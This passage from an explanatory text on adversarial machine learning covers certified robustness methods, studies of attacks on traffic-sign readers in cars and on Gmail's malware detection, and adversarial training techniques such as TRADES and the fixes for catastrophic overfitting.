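The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be small or very large. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) measured both for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but De Palma could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. A network trained to be easy to verify kept 70.71% under AutoAttack, and De Palma could certify 64.4% of the same 500 images. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but its true robust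 accuracy could be almost anywhere between 1% and 73%.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of these proof methods. It replaces each input value with the range of values the budget allows, then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no change within the budget can alter the label.

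The two-value classifier from earlier sections returns class 1 when 2a − b is positive, and its score at the input (0.3, 0.4) is 0.2. A network with two neurons can compute the same score:

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, 2b − a), score = h₁ − h₂.

At this input h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0.5. Both neurons stay positive nearby, so the score is still 2a − b and the minimum distance in L-infinity is still 0.067. IBP gives these ranges:

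| | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| b | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| h₁ | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| h₂ | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Score according to IBP | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| True range of the score | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.05 to 0.35 |

At a budget of 0.03, the score cannot fall below 0.05, which proves that the label is safe. At 0.05, the IBP range includes negative scores, so the proof fails even though no change of that size can alter the label. h₁ is lowest when b is 0.35 and h₂ is highest when b is 0.45, so the two extremes cannot occur together. IBP combines them anyway because it bounds each neuron separately. The largest budget it can certify here is 0.04, and in a deep network the bounds get looser with every layer.

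### CROWN and its successors

CROWN reduces the looseness by bounding each neuron with formulas in a and b instead of fixed numbers. In the example the formulas are exact: h₁ = a + b and h₂ = 2b − a. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2a − b. At a budget of 0.05, its lowest value is 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05, so CROWN certifies this budget. It would also certify any other budget below the true minimum distance of 0.067.

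The formulas stop being exact when a neuron might be either on or off. Suppose the sum entering a neuron can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The neuron's output is 0 for negative sums and equals the sum otherwise, so its graph bends at 0. CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at the left end of this range to 0.3 at the right end, so it allows an output of 0.075 at the bend, where the real output is 0.

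A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to get the best final bound. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, also splits the problem into two cases for an undecided neuron, one where it is off and one where it is on. Within each case, the neuron's graph is straight. The verifier keeps splitting, a procedure called branch and bound, until it has proved every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time. Thirty undecided neurons can produce over a billion cases, and De Palma notes that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with network size.

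Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, save time by running AutoAttack first and discarding the images it breaks. They then try IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN in that order, stopping when one succeeds. Branch and bound can run for up to 400 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10, the process took about three days at a budget of 2/255 and ten hours at 8/255, on part of one graphics processor. Most of the ten hours probably went on the roughly 85 images that survived AutoAttack but got no certificate, since 400 seconds on each would account for 34,000 of the 35,800 seconds.

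Even these methods need a network trained to be verifiable. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that training on IBP's loose bounds currently gives the best results, which is surprising because tighter bounds are available. De Palma attributes this to the loose bounds changing more smoothly during training. The best recent methods combine these loose bounds with adversarial examples.

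### Limiting how fast the score can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than K × r. If a two-class score is 0.2 away from zero, no change shorter than 0.2/K can alter the label. For the score 2a − b, K is √5 in L2, so the radius is 0.089, which is exactly the minimum distance.

For a deep network, the usual method is to multiply the constants of its layers, which gives a valid but loose bound. In the two-neuron network, the layers have constants of about 2.30 and 1.41, so the product is 3.26 and the radius shrinks to 0.061. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid much of this looseness by building the network from operations that preserve lengths or never increase them. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network, however deep. One pass through the network gives both the label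 and the certificate, which allowed them to certify models with up to two billion parameters.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, introduced in 2018, estimates a Lipschitz constant from samples instead of proving a limit on it. It draws batches of random points around an image, calculates the length of the gradient at each point, and records the largest value in each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. The score is the correct class's lead divided by that estimate, and is meant to be a distance within which the label cannot change.

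Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) compared CLEVER scores with the distances found by attacks on the same three CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 images, in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*. One network was trained normally, one on randomly altered images and one on adversarial examples. A CLEVER score larger than the attack's distance must be wrong, because the attack has already changed the label with a smaller change to the image.

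| Training | Norm | Average distance found by attacks | Average CLEVER score | Scores proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random alterations | L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial examples | L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Random alterations | L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

In the last row, the supposed lower bound is higher on average than the upper bound. The true error rates could be higher, because a better attack might reveal more wrong scores. These results used CLEVER's most thorough settings, with 500 batches of 1,024 samples, and the L2 scores took 19 to 32 hours per network. With five batches of five samples, 37% of the ordinary network's L2 scores were wrong.

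In 2018, Ian Goodfellow objected that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance. With the two-value classifier that rounds its inputs, for example, CLEVER would find a gradient of zero at almost every random point, wrongly implying that the score never changes. Siedel and colleagues suspect a related problem in the network trained on random alterations. Its training made it steady at random points, the only points CLEVER samples.

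In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove that a classifier has a certified radius if part of it obeys a Lipschitz limit. But their training checks the limit only at sampled points, so they describe the robustness they measured as empirical, not certified.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but it gives a real guarantee with a known chance of error. It turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at every input value. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label cannot change within an L2 distance of

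R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. Testers usually assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival, and the formula becomes

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

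If the decision boundary is flat and lies a distance R from the image, noise carries a copy across it only when the part of the noise pointing towards the boundary exceeds R. The share of copies that keep their label is then Φ(R/σ), and solving for R gives the formula. The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, because no other shape with the same share of votes can bring the smoothed classifier's boundary closer to the image.

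Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) classify 100 noisy copies to find the class that is probably predicted most often, then 10,000 more to estimate its probability. In the formula, they use a lower confidence limit that exceeds the true probability at most 0.1% of the time. Jung and Szyller use the same settings, and their classifier abstains if the limit is below 0.5.

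The number of samples caps the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which is always less than 1:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p₁ | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 24 million | 0.9999997 | 1.25 |

Stronger noise raises the cap in proportion but also makes the copies harder to classify. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore pass each copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports that certification is nearly ten times as fast.

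### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

When a network has been trained for verification, its certified accuracy for L-infinity changes is often close to its accuracy under attack. The last row of the table comes from De Palma and the rest from Melis and colleagues. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Images | L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
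|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

Training a network for certification lowers its clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network of the same design had a clean accuracy of 73.55%, about 20 points higher than the certified network's, and kept 41.99% under AutoAttack. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this budget is 40.39%, from a specialised Lipschitz network called SortNet. The much larger classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same budget, so certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy measured under attack.

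In L2, the main competitors are Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing. These results are from Hu and colleagues and from Hedayatnia and colleagues:

| Images | L2 budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
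| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so the 64% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Smoothing also needs 10,100 passes through the denoiser and classifier for every image. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses.

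When every value can change, an L2 radius covers only small changes, even if it looks large beside an L-infinity budget. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, an L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees safety only against changes of up to 1/388 per value, or about 0.7/255. On CIFAR-10, covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would take an L2 radius of 1.74.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes it was calculated for. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by almost their full range, far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. A classifier with a valid certificate for that budget may therefore still misclassify the shifted copy.

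A certificate does not show that the label is right. A classifier that labels a cat "dog" can have a certified radius within which it keeps making that mistake, and outside a test set nobody has the correct label to check against. Even a correct label may become wrong after a change within the budget, as when Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read them differently.

Finally, the proof applies to one exact computation, and the system in use may perform a different one. Randomized smoothing's guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so it is lost if a company saves money by classifying each image once without noise. Hu and colleagues' certificates depend on matrices that preserve lengths exactly. Their fast training method introduces small errors, which they correct at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). Rounding the finished weights to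 fit a smaller chip could reintroduce such errors, so a tester should certify the weights and arithmetic that the product will use. Resizing or compressing an upload also matters, because the certificate covers changes to the numbers that enter the network, not changes to the file a user sends.

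## Do laboratory results hold for systems in use?

A laboratory test usually feeds altered numbers directly into a classifier and records the label. In a product, the classifier is part of a larger system that also prepares the input and decides what to do with the label. An attack succeeds at the model level if it changes the label, and at the system level if it changes the final outcome, for example by making a car miss a stop sign or a mail service deliver a virus. The system-level success rate can be much lower or much higher than the model-level rate.

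### What happens before and after the classifier

Many attacks have to work through a camera. In a 2024 talk, Hammel showed an altered image file of a 50 speed-limit sign that a network classified as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. Given a smartphone photo of the altered image, the network recognised the speed limit with 99.9% confidence. The same perturbation also failed when Hammel added it to a picture of the sign in a different pose. Attacks on physical objects therefore use larger changes, such as stickers, and average the gradient over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions.

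Resizing can also remove a perturbation. Suppose a system halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack raised two of the four values by 8/255 and lowered the other two by the same amount, the average stays the same and the perturbation disappears. If it raised all four by 8/255, the average rises by 8/255 and the perturbation survives in full. An attacker who knows about the resizing can account for it when computing the perturbation, just as attackers defeated JPEG compression by approximating its gradient.

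Preparing an input for the model can also create a new weakness. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on image scaling, in which a picture shows something different after the system rescales it. The model labels the rescaled picture correctly, so the system's label is wrong for the original.

Systems in use can apply thresholds and human review to a classifier's output. Suppose a filter for forbidden images deletes any image that scores above 0.8, sends those scoring from 0.4 to 0.8 to a moderator, and publishes the rest. An attack that lowers an image's score from 0.95 to 0.45 changes the more likely label from "forbidden" to "allowed", but the image still goes to the moderator.

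Large platforms also run many checks in sequence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, in which the first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, and the deep networks that researchers usually attack are used mainly there. The first layer blocks rapid series of queries, which black-box attacks depend on. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The platform may ban the spammer, delete the post, set a puzzle or do nothing for a while.

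### A test of four cars

Many new cars use a camera to read traffic signs and show them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on these systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling US brands and agreed with the makers not to identify them. Car 1 reads only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits, and car 2 reads both, so there were five functions to test.

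The researchers chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred from one research model to another in physical tests. Each attack puts printed stickers on a real sign so that a detector no longer finds it. The stickers are visible, so the results do not show how the cars would respond to imperceptible perturbations of 8/255.

None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the models the attacks were designed for, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they made each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

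They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph, three times for each combination, in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed-limit sign. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Detector used to make it | Transfer success in the original paper | Car 2, stop sign | The other four functions |
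|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 12 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of pattern and car had no effect. Overall, 6 of the 90 runs succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But two of the six patterns hid the stop sign from car 2 in every run, so the low average understates the risk for people who drive that model. The attack with the highest published transfer rate failed on every car, while the one with the lowest rate worked on car 2, so the published rates were a poor guide to which attack would succeed.

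All three runs of each combination gave the same result, so the 90 runs provide less information than 90 independent runs would. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands, so the true share is probably smaller.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

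Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was one reason for the low success rate. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory every time, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

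With such a memory, one correct reading is enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign. The attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear only has to work once. If h is the chance of hiding the sign at any one moment, a is the chance of making a false sign appear, and the m moments are independent, the overall chances of success are

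hiding: hᵐ, appearing: 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ.

| Number of moments | Hiding, 90% chance at each | Appearing, 20% chance at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% |
| 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 89% |

In practice, the sticker, the camera and the light hardly change from one moment to the next, so the moments are not independent. If the sticker works now, it will probably also work a second later. The true chance of hiding the sign over ten moments is therefore likely to be between 35% and 90%, and the chance of making a false sign appear is probably between 20% and 89%.

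The cars in the test drove slowly, which gave them more chances to read the sign. A car covers the last 30 metres in about 13 seconds at 5 mph, but in less than three seconds at 25 mph. Hiding a sign may therefore be easier on a real street than it was in the car park.

Memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. None of the six patterns worked on car 1, which showed no such memory, while the only function that failed, car 2's stop-sign reader, has it. The cars' detectors probably differ in other ways that matter at least as much, but Wang and colleagues could not examine them.

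### Earlier attacks with memory taken into account

Researchers usually score a sign attack by the share of video frames in which it works, averaged over a range of distances. Wang and colleagues proposed two scores that allow for memory. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and measure the frame-by-frame success rate in each, f(i). For an attack that hides a sign, the new score is

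SysHA = Π f(i)^(m/n), where m = d/(vt).

Π means multiplying over all the stretches, d is the distance at which the detector normally finds the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is how long the car must detect a sign to store it in memory. SysAA, the score for appearing attacks, is 1 minus the chance that the attack fails at every moment.

The scores are for research models, tested outdoors on printed stop signs at distances of up to 30 metres. Each white-box figure comes from the model used to create the attack, and each transfer figure is an average over six other models.

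| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's average success rate can mislead because the attack worked much better from farther away. In the white-box test, it hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car that kept results from earlier frames would almost certainly recognise the sign before reaching it.

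The new scores also reversed a comparison between two attacks from the SIB paper. Frame by frame, the white-box hiding attack looked about three times as successful as the appearing attack. With memory, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other models, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%. An addition to RP2 that makes false signs work over a wider range of distances also helped much less with memory. It raised the average over frames from below 70% to above 80%, but raised the score with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

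These scores depend heavily on t, which the researchers could only show to be one second or less. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames at every distance, and the car approaches from 30 metres at 25 mph. SysHA is 75% if the car needs one second to remember the sign, but 0.3% if it needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over 20 values of t between these limits. When t is short, the scores probably understate how often hiding attacks would work, because the formula wrongly treats neighbouring video frames as independent.

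The car test included only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the car test, later tested appearing attacks on commercial cars. The team used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector reads as a traffic sign. Someone could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van. The attack succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign readers of two leading car brands. This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but the two studies used different attacks, so memory may not explain the difference.

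Detecting a traffic sign where there is none counts as an error only if people do not see a sign there too. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants mistook pictures made by an earlier method for real traffic signs, so a car that reads such a picture as a stop sign makes the same mistake as most of them.

### Getting malware through Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that got malware past Gmail's security checks. Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware on each attachment, then uses file-type detectors to choose which specialised scanner should examine it. The attack targeted one of these detectors, a neural network called Magika that Google had released publicly, instead of the scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, Gmail may never run the PDF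 scanner on it.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most, tries new values for them, and keeps the best change. With no other restrictions, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files. The researchers then allowed changes only in places such as comments and file names, so that the file would still open and work. With this restriction, changing thirteen bytes was enough for 90% success on each of seven common file types.

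The number of altered bytes is an L0 budget, but it does not measure whether anyone would notice the changes. Malware with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful as malware with 13, provided it still runs. Nasr and colleagues use this number to compare how hard different versions of the detector are to fool.

The 90% figure applies only to the model. To get malware through the whole system, the researchers also had to get past checks that don't use neural networks. Gmail blocks files ending in ".exe" and seems to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classifies it. The researchers therefore chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed the ".pdf" ending. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled, and it opened normally on a computer running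 Ubuntu. This shows that the attack is possible, but one file is not enough to establish a success rate for the whole system.

Gmail was easier to attack because it used the same weights as the public version of Magika. When the researchers designed their attack on a copy trained from a different random start, changing ten bytes fooled the original only 35% of the time. Attacking several such copies together raised the rate. Google has since deployed a strengthened version, and a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time.

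Comparable system-level figures are harder to find in medicine. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that perturbations of 0.004, about 1/255, cut the accuracy of image classifiers to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. These were laboratory models, not products in hospitals, where an attacker would have to alter the scan after the machine recorded it and before the classifier read it. Commercial image-labelling services are easier to reach, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found attacks on them less effective than research papers had reported.

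### What real attackers do

Criminals have strong reasons to fool spam filters and phishing detectors, but Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign that they use gradients to do it. In August 2022, the researchers searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined the records of a commercial phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the sites that phishers imitate. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to look through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the detector's training data for other reasons, for example because a company had a new logo.

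The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks, and some combined several. In 25, the phishers had changed the style of the company's name. They had blurred the logo in 23, cropped it or other parts of the page in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires access to a model.

This sample could easily have missed gradient attacks because it contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful attack might make the detector classify a page as legitimate with high confidence, and an analyst would never see that page. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker used a gradient or a good guess. They write on their conference poster that perhaps attackers do compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it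 yet.

The main explanation for attackers' simple methods is the work that more sophisticated ones take. The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued that calculating an adversarial example takes little work compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern. A ranking by query count leaves out this kind of work, which can take experts weeks. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning pair used 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries but, working alone, finished on day 12. These dates overstate the winners' effort, because they spent part of the time waiting to see what their rivals did.

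*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients or freely query them, and the simplest attacks alter traffic blindly. However, the paper relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it adds no new evidence on that point.

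### Whether worst-case tests are still worthwhile

If attackers rarely use gradients, a company might do better to spend its money on something other than robust training. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies would. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan could more easily change the patient's written record. The paper recommends trying measures such as identity checks, frequent retraining and random audits before robust training.

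They support this with a simple cost calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks give the robust model no extra errors. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = pA.

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This limit rises to 8.7 points if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. It could be much higher where a single missed stop sign could kill someone.

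Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can reverse-engineer on their own computers. Researchers found that the antivirus program Cylance contained a list of features it treated as signs of harmless software, and that adding text from this list to malware got the malware past the detector. Gmail was similarly exposed because anyone could download Magika, its file-type classifier. Attackers may also need less expertise in future, because AI agents can already carry out some attacks on published defences without human help.

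Worst-case tests can help with safety even when nobody is attacking the system. *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, a study of brain-scan data, used the fast gradient sign method partly because sensitivity to small adversarial changes may indicate how well a model copes with ordinary noise. If no change within a budget can alter a label, then no noise within that budget can either. But a model that fails the test may still cope well with noise, as Rossolini's experiments showed.

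Most of the phishing detector's errors had ordinary causes, such as redesigned logos and unfamiliar backgrounds. Its developers could have found more of these errors by testing it on new page designs than by running a gradient attack.

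## How do test results change the way models are trained?

When an attack finds errors, a developer can add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. One round is rarely enough, because training moves the decision boundary and a new attack can find errors elsewhere. Adversarial training therefore repeats the attack against the current model on every batch of training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack in 2014, and Madry and colleagues used PGD instead in 2018.

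### One batch of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

min(θ) E [ max(δ) L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255.

E is the average over the training images, and f is the network with parameters θ. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack that testers use. Standard adversarial training takes each batch through four steps, shown here with the batch and attack settings that Bartoldson and colleagues chose:

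1. Take 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

The ten attack steps make each batch about nine times as expensive as in ordinary training.

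A linear classifier illustrates the effect of adversarial training. Suppose that, with all weights set to 1, one strong input adds 0.2 to the correct class's score and a hundred weak inputs add 0.02 each. The weak inputs add 2.0 in total, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies mostly on them. An attack that can change each input by up to 0.03 reduces the weak inputs' total from 2.0 to −1.0, but the strong input still adds 0.17. Adversarial training therefore shifts weight to the strong input. The model loses some useful evidence about unaltered images, which is one reason its clean accuracy falls.

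### What TRADES changes

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β · max(δ) D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first part rewards the right answer on the original image. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Here it measures how far the attack can move the model's class probabilities. This part does not use the correct label and only rewards steady answers. β sets the weight of this second part. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with this loss, at β = 5, instead of the one in step 3 above.

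Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a cat photograph and 60% after the attack. With two classes, the first part of the loss is 0.11 and D is 0.23. A less confident model that gives 60% both times has a first part of 0.51 and a D of zero. At β = 1 the first model has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.51. At β = 5 its loss rises to 1.24 while the second model's stays at 0.51, so training favours the second model. Robust networks tend to be less confident. On CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, Salvatore and colleagues report typical confidences of 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks.

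The best β depends on the network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) raised β from 2 to 6 on one transformer. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy did not improve. It peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and was 70.69% at β = 6.

### How one-step training can collapse

Training with a one-step attack is much cheaper. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods on the same small network, with no images beyond CIFAR-10's own training set. These are four of the results, averaged over three runs:

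| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD, with weights averaged over training | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| Plain one-step attack | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| NuAT (one step, plus a penalty for unsteady answers) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |

However, one-step training can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a network whose accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the drop took only 75 batches. The network still resisted the one-step attack and its clean accuracy rose, so the failure was not visible in the training loop.

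The network had learned to mask its gradients. The cosine similarity between the one-step attack's direction and the direction PGD found fell from 0.82 before the collapse to 0.00 afterwards. The training images were then no longer adversarial, and the network was in effect training on harmless noise.

If a tester finds high accuracy under a one-step attack and almost none under ten steps, the training attack has stopped working, and a larger network or more images would not fix it. The developer can add attack steps, which takes more computation, or go back to weights from before the collapse. Pan chose the second remedy, using a running average of the weights that kept its robust accuracy at 44% to 46% while the current weights collapsed. Pan's program runs ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and replaces the current weights with the average if accuracy has dropped too far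 below its best value. Pan's training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without these resets and in none of four runs with them. The resets do not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, because its average drifts too, so Pan combined them with penalties for unstable outputs.

The developer then needs a different attack to check the repair. A collapsed network would still score well against the one-step attack, and a three-step attack showed accuracy rising to 86% during the collapse. Ten-step PGD is not an independent check either, because Pan used it to trigger the resets and choose the final weights. Under AutoAttack, the repaired networks scored 50.45%, almost the same as networks trained using PGD with averaged weights. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured accuracy. In Pan and Yao's comparison, a one-step method called ELLE averaged 47.19% under 50-step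 PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack.

### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench shows how robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen. All these models are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. The first number in each name is the depth and the second is the width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Madry) | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
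| 2019 (TRADES) | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
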